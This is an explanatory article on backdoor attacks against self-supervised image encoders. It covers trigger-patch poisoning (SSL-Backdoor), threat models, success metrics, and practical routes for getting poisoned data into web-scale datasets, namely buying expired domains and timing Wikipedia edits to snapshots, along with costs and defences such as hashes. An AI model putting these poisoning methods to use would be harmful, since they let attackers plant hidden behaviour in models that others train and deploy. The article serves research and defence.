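# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised vision models through poisoned training data

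## How self-supervised encoders are trained and what the attacker controls

A backdoor attack on a self-supervised vision model plants a hidden response in an image-recognition system while the system is being built. The finished system classifies ordinary photographs normally, but it assigns photographs containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a target class that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a traffic-sign reader might classify any sign with a small coloured sticker on it as a priority sign. Research on the subject dates from 2021, when two teams each described their attack as the first. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tampered with training images in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, and Jia, Liu and Gong tampered with an already trained network in *BadEncoder*.

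In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels every training image, for example as "truck" or "tabby cat", and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Self-supervised learning instead trains the network on a task made from the images themselves, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, so it needs no labels. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a standard image network, produces 2,048 features per image. The features don't come with class names, but images with similar content tend to have similar features, so a few labelled examples can later be enough to tell classes apart.

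### From collected images to a classifier

Training a self-supervised encoder starts with collecting images. Saha and colleagues cite SEER, a model trained on a billion public Instagram images, and are sure that nobody inspected the images first. Inspecting that many images takes about as much work as labelling them, which self-supervised learning is meant to avoid. How much of a web dataset an outsider could alter is a separate empirical question.

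The next step is pre-training, the self-supervised training that produces the encoder. It takes a lot of computing power. Jia and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a company such as Google or OpenAI pre-trains an encoder and shares it with customers, who build on it. A customer gathers a small labelled set of images for its task, passes each image through the encoder, and trains a downstream classifier on the resulting features. In the simplest setup, the encoder stays frozen (its weights no longer change) and the classifier is linear. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

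Researchers use the same arrangement, called linear evaluation, to measure an encoder's quality, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still treats it as a standard protocol. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) reached 76.5% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, matching a ResNet-50 trained on all the labels. The attack papers often use far fewer labels. Saha and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1% or 10% of the labels in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where 1% is about 13 images per class.

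The classifier receives only features, so a fault in the encoder affects its predictions even if the customer's labelled set is flawless. If the encoder gives triggered images the features of trucks, a classifier that has learned to recognise trucks from those features will classify the images as trucks.

### Two views of one image

The methods that matter most for these attacks are MoCo v2, SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, all of them forms of two-view training. A view is a randomly cropped and altered copy of an image, and two-view training makes the features of two views of one image similar. SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and their co-workers introduced, repeats these steps:

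1. The training program draws a batch of $N$ images from the pre-training set.
2. It makes two views of each image. For each view it cuts out a random region, resizes it to a fixed size, sometimes mirrors it, distorts the colours and applies a blur.
3. The encoder $f$ turns each of the $2N$ views into features $h$. A small extra network, the projection head $g$, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, with 128 entries in the default setting.
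4. The program computes a loss, a number that falls as matching views become more alike and as views of different images become less alike.
5. It adjusts the weights of $f$ and $g$ slightly so as to lower the loss.

After training the program discards $g$ and keeps $f$.

The random alterations in step 2, called augmentation, largely determine what the encoder learns. Two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours, so with cropping alone, a network can match them by colour without learning anything about the objects in them. Colour distortion prevents this. Two crops can also overlap, one can lie inside the other, or they can come from neighbouring parts of the picture with nothing in common. Training pulls their features together in every case, so unrelated things in the same image can end up with similar features, which several attacks exploit.

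SimCLR and MoCo v2 use what is essentially one loss. In the form in which Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, write it, the loss for a batch is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^1,z_i^2)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^1,z_i^2)/\tau\right)+\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}_i}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^1,z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

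Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $i$ indexes them. The vectors $z_i^1$ and $z_i^2$ belong to the two views of image $i$, which form the positive pair. The set $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the negative examples, which are views of other images, and $z_k$ is the vector of one of them. The function $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u^\top v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller value gives differences in similarity more weight. The logarithm is natural.

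In an invented example with $\tau=0.2$, three negatives each have similarity 0.1 to the first view. If the positive pair has similarity 0.5, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss for that image is about 0.34. If the pair's similarity rises to 0.9, the fraction rises to about 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. Training can also lower the loss by making the negatives less similar to the first view. The formula has no term for what a picture shows, so if two photographs of trucks fall into the same batch, their views count as negatives for each other.

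SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, which supplies $2(N-1)$ of them for each pair, so it benefits from very large batches. A batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives. MoCo v2, introduced by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, instead takes them from a queue of vectors saved from earlier batches. A second encoder produces these vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the main encoder's, which keeps older and newer entries comparable. With batches of 256 images, MoCo v2 reached 67.5% accuracy on ImageNet under linear evaluation, against 66.6% for SimCLR with batches of 8,192 and equally long training.

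### Training without negative examples

Negatives prevent collapse, where the encoder gives the same output for every image. Such an encoder would be useless, but it would score perfectly if training only rewarded similarity between two views. BYOL and SimSiam have no negatives and avoid collapse by treating the two sides of the comparison differently.

BYOL (Grill, Strub et al., 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) uses two networks, an online network and a target network. The online network processes one view, and a small network on top of it, the predictor, predicts the target network's output for the other view. The loss is $2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(q,z')$, where $q$ is the prediction and $z'$ is the target network's output. This loss updates only the online network. The target network's weights $\xi$ follow the online weights $\theta$ by the rule $\xi\leftarrow m\xi+(1-m)\theta$, with $m$ rising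 from 0.996 to 1. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the second network as well. In SimSiam one encoder processes both views. The predictor turns $z_1$ into $p_1$ and $z_2$ into $p_2$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}\left(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}\left(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)\right)$$

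where "stopgrad" means that the weight update treats the vector inside the brackets as a constant. The operation looks like a technicality, but without it the loss quickly fell to its minimum of −1 and accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level among 1,000 classes. With it, accuracy was 67.7%. Why this works is less clear. Chen and He proposed that the method alternates between two hidden optimisation problems, while *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) credits a part of the gradient that counteracts the drift of all features towards a common centre.

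An attacker does not need to resolve that dispute, because all four methods train the encoder to produce similar features for two views of the same image. Whoever supplied the image controls what those views can contain.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a response that an attacker builds into a model during training and can later activate with a trigger. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an image altered at test time, usually through small pixel changes calculated to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor attacker can add the same trigger to any number of images without a new calculation for each one. Researchers had found that self-supervised learning makes models more robust to adversarial examples, but *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the CTRL attack, concluded that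 this benefit may not extend to backdoors.

Attackers use poisoning, the insertion of harmful training data, for several purposes. Some poisoning only lowers a model's overall accuracy, which a victim can notice by testing the model. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images roughly unchanged. The untargeted backdoor, which has a trigger but no target class, is a borderline case. Saha and colleagues pasted a trigger onto 5% of the images in ImageNet-100, chosen at random from all classes. Accuracy on triggered test images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than one point. They attributed the weak effect to the trigger appearing with every class, which kept the encoder from associating it strongly with any of them.

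### Why the attacker cannot simply relabel images

Against a supervised classifier there is an easy recipe, known from an attack called BadNets. The attacker pastes the trigger onto pictures of cats, dogs and ships, labels them all "truck", and adds them to the training data. The objective that Li and colleagues give for such an attack adds two losses together:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{trigger}}$$

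$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which penalizes the classifier for predictions that differ from the correct labels, averaged over the clean images. $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the same penalty averaged over the triggered images, with the target class $t$ as the label for every image. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two losses.

The two-view losses contain no term that corresponds to $t$. Suppose the attacker uploads a thousand cat pictures with the trigger on them. Pre-training makes the features of each picture's two views similar, but does nothing to move them towards the features of trucks. The label "truck" is introduced only when the customer labels a separate, clean set of images that the attacker never touches. An attacker without labels therefore has to link the trigger to trucks within the pictures, for instance by adding it to pictures that already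 show trucks. The trigger then affects the predicted label only through the features. Models that learn from pictures with captions are an intermediate case, and Dai and colleagues left them out of their comparison because changing a caption is much like changing a label.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is the set of assumptions a security paper makes about an attacker. Here, the attacker wants a downstream classifier built on the poisoned encoder to assign images containing the trigger to the target class, and to handle all other images about as well as a classifier built on a clean encoder. Performing well on those other images keeps the attack hidden, because a customer who tests only ordinary images won't notice a problem.

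Data-only attackers know little about the victim. In the threat model of Saha and colleagues, the attacker needs no information about the network's architecture, the optimiser or the training settings. Li and colleagues add that the attacker does not know whether the customer will train only a classifier or also adjust the encoder's weights. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, likewise assume the attacker does not know the pre-training method. An attack can satisfy these assumptions and still work much better against one method than another, and the attacker could not foresee the difference.

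A data-only attacker can only get a limited number of images into the pre-training set. Li and colleagues set the limit at 1% of the images in their main comparison, and the Noisy Alignment paper gives 0.5% as an example. The attacker cannot choose which images appear in the same batch, control the random crops, or access the labelled set or the classifier's training.

An attacker who controls training can do much more. In BadEncoder, the best-known attack of this type, the attacker is either a dishonest provider or a third party who modifies a clean encoder and republishes it.

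| | Data-only attack | Training-control attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | A small share of the pre-training images | The encoder's weights |
| How it reaches the victim | The victim collects the images | The victim downloads the encoder |
| Control over training the encoder | None | Full |
| Images the attacker needs | Images of the target class; for some attacks, others as well | Images of the target class and a set of unlabelled images |
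| Access to the customer's labelled set | None | None |
| Can a victim avoid it by training an encoder in-house? | Not if the images come from open sources | Yes |

Chen, Gui and their co-workers treat the training-control attack as an upper bound on what poisoned data alone can achieve, since an attacker who sets the training objective can optimise for the backdoor directly. The two types also require different experimental work. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) could use publicly available backdoored encoders to test BadEncoder, but for CTRL it had to pre-train on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, for 800 epochs (passes through the data) with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, also list attacks through federated learning, where several parties train one encoder together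 and a dishonest participant sends in manipulated updates.

### Assumptions that differ from paper to paper

Even among data-only attacks, the attacker's assumed capabilities differ. Dai and colleagues compared six such attacks: SSL-Backdoor (by Saha and colleagues), PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment. All six require the attacker to have reference images, which are images of the target class used to build the poisoned ones. This requirement is easy to meet for common objects such as stop signs, because anyone can find pictures of them online. SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO alter the reference images. The other three combine reference images, or objects cut from them, with other material in one picture.

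The attacks differ more in how much the attacker must know about the downstream task. In PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, the attacker starts with a particular task and a class within it. The remaining four attacks tie the trigger to a class in the pre-training data, so the attacker does not need to know who will use the encoder or for what task. However, these attacks can hit a chosen target only if a matching class exists downstream. In the experiments of *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), the attacker learned which downstream label the trigger produced only after the model was in use. The same attack becomes targeted when the pre-training and downstream data share categories.

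Finally, the attacks differ in whether they assume that the pre-training data contain images of the target class other than the attacker's own. SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment assume that they do. According to Dai and colleagues, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder depend on there being none, because clean images of the class would compete with the trigger. An attacker could hardly count on this for a target like "truck" in a web-scale collection, but it is more plausible for a rare or newly designed object.

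### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of the pre-training images that the attacker supplied or altered. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 images, or about 1,300 in each of its 100 classes, so a rate of 0.5% means $0.005\times130{,}000=650$ images. Saha and colleagues reached that number by putting the trigger on half the images of one class. The same rate on the full ImageNet would require 6,500 images, but a typical class has only about 1,300. An attacker who alters only images of one target class therefore cannot poison much more than 0.1% of that dataset.

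Poisoning rates from small datasets do not translate easily to large ones. In a collection of a billion images, 0.5% would be five million images, and 650 images would be 0.000065%. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a larger dataset, where they would make up a smaller share. In their test on ImageNet-100, the attack had almost no effect at 0.05%, but that rate meant only about 65 poisoned images, so the result does not show whether the number or the share was too small.

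The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class. Saha and colleagues instead report false positives, the number of triggered images wrongly assigned to the target class. Their test set has 5,000 images, 4,950 of them from other classes, so 1,000 false positives correspond to a success rate of about 20%. Some other papers include triggered images from the target class when they calculate the success rate. If a ten-class classifier is right 80% of the time, ignores the trigger and spreads its errors evenly, the success rate would be about 2% without those images and about 10% with them. A reported success rate of 10% on ten classes may therefore mean that the attack had no effect.

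Clean accuracy is the downstream classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger, and it is informative only when compared with the accuracy obtained using an unpoisoned encoder. In the main experiment of Saha and colleagues, clean accuracy for MoCo v2 was 50.1% with the poisoned encoder and 49.9% with the clean one. Results on triggered images need the same comparison, because a visible patch covers part of the picture and can lower accuracy without a backdoor. The patch lowered accuracy with the clean encoder from 49.9% to 47.0%.

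## How poisoned images can enter a web-scale dataset

Research on poisoned encoders usually assumes that the attacker already has images in the pre-training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the images could get there and measures how much data each would have affected. Split-view poisoning affects datasets that consist of links to images, and frontrunning affects datasets built from scheduled copies of pages that anyone can edit.

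### Datasets made of links

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each paired with text, usually a caption from the page where the image appeared. Anyone training on the dataset must download the images separately. Carlini and colleagues cite storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for not distributing the images themselves. The images behind LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion addresses, would fill several hundred terabytes. LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation that compiled the list, states that it has never distributed any images. Smaller datasets work the same way. For example, according to *Theia* (2026), the public release of Incidents1M contains labels and addresses but no image files.

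The dataset's list of image addresses stays fixed after publication, but the images at those addresses can change before a trainer downloads them, often months or years later. Split-view poisoning exploits this delay by replacing images after the curator has seen them. The cheapest way to do this is to buy expired domains. Owners only lease domain names, and once an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve any file at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after the purchase, but not before, gets the substituted images, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download it.

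The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list. This restricts attacks on models that learn from captions. An encoder trained only on images ignores captions, so the attacker controls the whole training example. The attacker also replaces the image after the curators have filtered the dataset. In the LAION pipeline, a model scores how well each original image fits its caption, and the curators drop poor matches (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*). A replacement image escapes this check unless the trainer repeats it.

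### How much an attacker could have bought

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, seven that pair images with captions and three older ones that pair photographs of faces with names. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar offered it for sale, excluding domains that resellers already held. The table gives their figures; the last two columns are lower bounds.

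| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
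| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| CC3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and that same day an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains collected earliest to expire.

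At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. The price is this low because one domain can host many of the listed images. These figures are from 2022 and 2023, and since then other domains will have lapsed and buyers will have taken some of the old ones.

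Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To measure this, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests the domains received for a year, about 15 million a month. Because search engines and other crawlers also visit old addresses, the team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on the purchased domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for such addresses. For CC3M, this rule cut 2,401 visitors to 64. Across all the datasets, the team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The purchased domains gave the team control of 0.01% of each dataset, according to Carlini's talk abstract *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*.

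The researchers' servers answered every image request with "not found", so they poisoned nobody's data and left downloaders no worse off than if the domains had stayed expired. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody wrote to claim one. To test how poisoned images would affect a model, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of the dataset.

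### From small test datasets to 400 million images

Researchers have tested several attacks on encoders at poisoning rates around 0.5%, on datasets a few thousand times smaller than LAION-400M. At that rate, an attacker would have to poison 2 million of LAION-400M's 400 million images, compared with 40,000 at 0.01%. At the measured prices, $1,000 would have bought expired domains holding at least 0.05% of the images, about 200,000, which is a tenth of what a 0.5% attack needs. All the expired domains together held about 2.9 million images, so an attacker who wanted 2 million would have needed around 70% of those images, including some on domains that were not for sale. In LAION-2B-en, expired domains held only 0.29% of the images, so buying all of them would not have been enough to reach 0.5%.

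Saha and colleagues used 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100, less than a sixtieth of the 40,000 images that $60 would have bought. Web-scale poisoning is therefore cheap if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images. If it needs a fixed share of the dataset, expired domains alone are probably not enough.

Carlini and colleagues tested a poisoning attack at full scale by training a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each of ten target pictures. The attack succeeded on six of the ten, which the model gave the wrong label that the team had chosen. However, this model learned from captions, and the team had picked entries whose captions already named the wrong label. Each attack also targeted one particular picture, which is easier than teaching the model to respond to a trigger in any picture. The informative test for an image-only encoder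 would be a backdoor attack with about 40,000 poisoned images among 400 million.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Frontrunning requires only brief control of a website's content. Carlini and colleagues studied it on Wikipedia, where editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so dataset builders use the official snapshots, which came out twice a month for English Wikipedia. If a malicious edit is in place when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the site.

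An attacker therefore has to know when the program will copy a given article. A full English snapshot took nearly a day, but the program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the team could predict the copying time of most articles to within about 30 minutes. They also found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

The team used these measurements to make a cautious estimate. The edit history shows only an interval within which the program must have copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the interval began and survived until it ended. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The team made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that edit limits and account bans would keep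 a real attacker well below these shares.

These figures concern text, and they matter most for language models, many of which train on Wikipedia. Split-view poisoning is the more direct threat to image encoders. Frontrunning would matter for an image dataset if its builders copied an editable site at times outsiders could predict.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues recommend defending against split-view poisoning with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes. Changing a single byte changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. The curator publishes the hash $h_i=H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ on the list. The trainer downloads a file $x_i'$ from the same address, computes $H(x_i')$ and discards the file if it differs from $h_i$.

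Before the study, only FaceScrub and PubFig came with such hashes, and most of the popular download scripts ignored them. The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets then added hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION lists in the table. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

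Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because websites alter images for ordinary reasons. A site may compress its photographs more strongly, resize or crop them, or upload a sharper version. The picture looks much the same to a person, but its bytes no longer match the hash, so the trainer discards it. The team had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless.

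A perceptual hash changes little when a picture still looks similar, so using one would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and a faint trigger added to the original picture might hardly change the hash.

Reviewers at the security conference that published the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that practically every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks, including three that appeared after the first version of their paper. They added that the maintainers of LAION-400M had made its hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but trainers have a strong reason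 to leave the check off when using it would lose them two thirds of their images.

Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the curator computed their hashes. If an attacker puts poisoned photographs online before collection starts and the curator collects them, they will pass every later hash check.

Carlini and colleagues propose defending against frontrunning by copying articles in random order over a longer period, or by holding a snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Editors of the English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, about $1-2.5/24\approx90\%$ of them would be protected from a randomly timed edit, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring it. Holding snapshots for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors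 catch from 50% to 90%. Both measures depend on moderators noticing the change, and they may miss one that affects only how a model reads the page. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### What has changed since 2023

LAION computed image hashes in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study. In December 2023, it withdrew LAION-5B after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION then compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, which allowed it to remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries in August 2024.

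LAION also claims that the hashes keep unknown images out of training sets built from the list. This is true only if the person downloading the images checks them against the hashes. LAION assembled the list in summer 2022, months before it computed the hashes. If it computed them from a fresh download, any image swapped in the meantime would pass the check.

Trainers still use such lists. In June 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, showed 4,269 downloads of the cleaned English list in the previous month, although that figure counts downloads of the list, not the images. The downloader that *Theia* describes for Incidents1M checks that each file arrived complete, but a substituted image would also pass that check.

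CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance warns of both split-view and frontrunning poisoning, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

### Curation in the DINO family

Teams that train the largest image-only encoders often assemble their own collections, so the prices for expired domains don't apply directly. *DINOv2* (2023) describes an encoder trained on 142 million images selected from a pool of 1.2 billion. The team took image links from a public archive of crawled web pages, so these images could also have changed between the crawl and the download. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), used a pool of images from public Instagram posts, where an attacker would need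 accounts instead of domains. The encoder in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used 161 million images, most of them selected from an in-house pool of 2 billion.

No person inspects these image pools. The DINOv2 team first removed near-duplicates. They then used an existing encoder to turn each image into features and kept images whose features were close to those of images in trusted datasets, typically the four nearest neighbours of each trusted image. For the main part of its collection, the DINOv3 team grouped a pool of roughly 17 billion images by similarity and sampled from the groups to cover visual concepts evenly, which produced 1.689 billion images.

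This selection is meant to improve quality and variety, and it could either hinder or help poisoning. Removing near-duplicates would defeat an attacker who uploads one picture a thousand times, but it would do little against a trigger pasted onto a thousand different photographs. Selection by similarity could help the attacker. A photograph of a truck with a small patch in one corner still looks mostly like a truck, so it has a good chance of being close to a trusted truck image. If an attacker got 10,000 such photographs into the DINOv2 pool and all of them survived, their share would rise from 0.0008% of the pool to 0.007% of the training set, because the selection discards most of the other images. In practice some would be discarded too, and an attacker could not easily predict which. Gupta and Passerone conclude that such pipelines can be poisoned in several ways because they depend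 on unvetted outside data.

### Evidence of real incidents

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used their first attack by searching for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, they found one such domain, owned by a reseller who returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This search would miss poisoned images that were online before the curators collected them, as well as any poisoning after August 2022. LAION's account of its 2024 revision doesn't report deliberate poisoning either. The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

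The closest thing to a real incident appears to have been an accident. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, were looking for outliers in CC3M when they found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. The pictures made up about 0.03% of the 2.3 million entries they could still download. The team suspected that the repetition alone had created a backdoor, so they trained a model on the data and used an optimisation method to reconstruct a trigger for that caption. Adding the reconstructed pattern to ImageNet test images gave an attack success rate of 92.4%. The same procedure gave 98.9% for a publicly available model trained on Conceptual 12M. A pattern found by optimisation can sometimes fool an untampered model too, so the high rates don't prove that the cakes were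 the cause. Both models were also trained on captions, and the repeated caption gave the cake pictures a common label that an image-only encoder would not receive.

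## SSL-Backdoor: a visible patch on images of one class

In Saha and colleagues' SSL-Backdoor, the attacker links the trigger to the target class by pasting a small coloured square onto photographs that already show that class. If the target is "Rottweiler", some of the Rottweiler photographs in the collection have the square somewhere in the picture, and no other photographs do.

Pre-training and the training of the downstream classifier then run as usual.

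### The main experiment

The team used ImageNet-100 and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to limit the computation needed to train many encoders. Training one MoCo v2 encoder took about 12 hours on two graphics cards. The ten triggers came from an earlier backdoor study. Each was a blurry square of random colours, 50 by 50 pixels, covering about 5% of the image. The team paired each trigger with one target class and pasted it at random positions on half of that class's images, or 0.5% of the dataset.

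Besides MoCo v2 and BYOL, they tested MSF ("mean shift"), an extension of BYOL. MSF makes the features of one view similar to those of the other view and its ten nearest neighbours, which are the stored views with the most similar features. The team trained each classifier on 1% of the labels and kept the poisoned photographs out of the labelled set. For the test, they pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 validation images.

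With poisoned encoders, the classifier wrongly assigned an average of 461 triggered images to the target class for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF. The averages were between 13 and 23 with clean encoders. The table gives the poisoned-encoder results as success rates over the 4,950 images from other classes.

| Target class | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas mask | 4.7% | 74.4% | 26.4% |
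| Goose | 7.1% | 53.2% | 12.3% |
| Tabby cat | 29.9% | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| Laptop | 10.6% | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| Pirate ship | 9.4% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Rottweiler | 9.3% | 19.5% | 0.3% |
| Ambulance | 2.1% | 18.5% | 50.9% |
| American lobster | 13.2% | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| Pickup truck | 1.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 4.9% | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| **Average** | **9.3%** | **29.1%** | **16.8%** |

The averages combine widely different results for different target classes. With BYOL, three quarters of the triggered images were classified as the target when it was "gas mask", but only 6% when it was "vacuum cleaner". The ranking of classes also changes with the method. "Tabby cat" was the easiest target with MoCo v2 and almost impossible with MSF, while "ambulance" was the easiest with MSF and one of the hardest with MoCo v2.

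It is also unclear how much of the spread comes from the classes themselves. Each class had its own trigger, and some colour patterns may work better than others. Chance during training may also contribute. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), tested one BYOL encoder with "Rottweiler" as the target at intervals during pre-training. It produced 73 false positives after 20 epochs, 3,145 after 60 and 1,787 after 80. Accuracy on ordinary images rose steadily over the same period, while the attack grew stronger at first and then fluctuated widely.

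The same team, which includes two members of the original team, repeated the main experiment and got higher averages of 14% for MoCo v2 and 42% for BYOL. Dai and colleagues separately retested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning and measured about 13% and 39%, respectively. BYOL was more vulnerable than MoCo v2 in all three studies.

### More labels make the attack stronger

Saha and colleagues found that the backdoor was more effective when the customer had a larger labelled set. With 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average success rate rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 38% for BYOL and 30% for MSF. For BYOL with "gas mask" as the target, the success rate reached 86%, and accuracy on triggered images fell to 11%.

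In the first version of the paper, from 2021, Saha and colleagues also poisoned every image of the target class, testing five classes. MoCo v2 averaged 1,058 false positives (21%) with 1% of the labels and 2,383 (48%) with all of them. For BYOL with all the labels, the paper's table lists an average of 2,463, but its five results average 3,292 (67%).

The papers don't explain why more labels help the attacker. One plausible reason is that a better-trained classifier makes fuller use of the features, including those the trigger shares with the target class. The extra labels can't correct the error, because no labelled image contains the trigger.

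### Why the square comes to stand for the class

Saha and colleagues first thought that random cropping made the attack work. One crop of a poisoned photograph might contain the square while the other shows only the dog. Two-view training makes the features of the two crops similar, which would teach the encoder to give the square features like those of a dog.

For the version published at CVPR in 2022, the researchers tested the cropping explanation and abandoned it. They changed MoCo v2 so that one view of each poisoned photograph came from the copy with the square and the other from the clean original. The square could then appear in at most one view, as the explanation requires. With this change, false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder.

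Perhaps the encoder had never learned to recognise the square under these conditions. To check this, the team added the square to another 0.5% of the images, chosen at random from all classes, and let it appear in both views of each. This should teach the encoder what the square looks like without tying it to a class. This produced 47 false positives, so the attack still didn't work.

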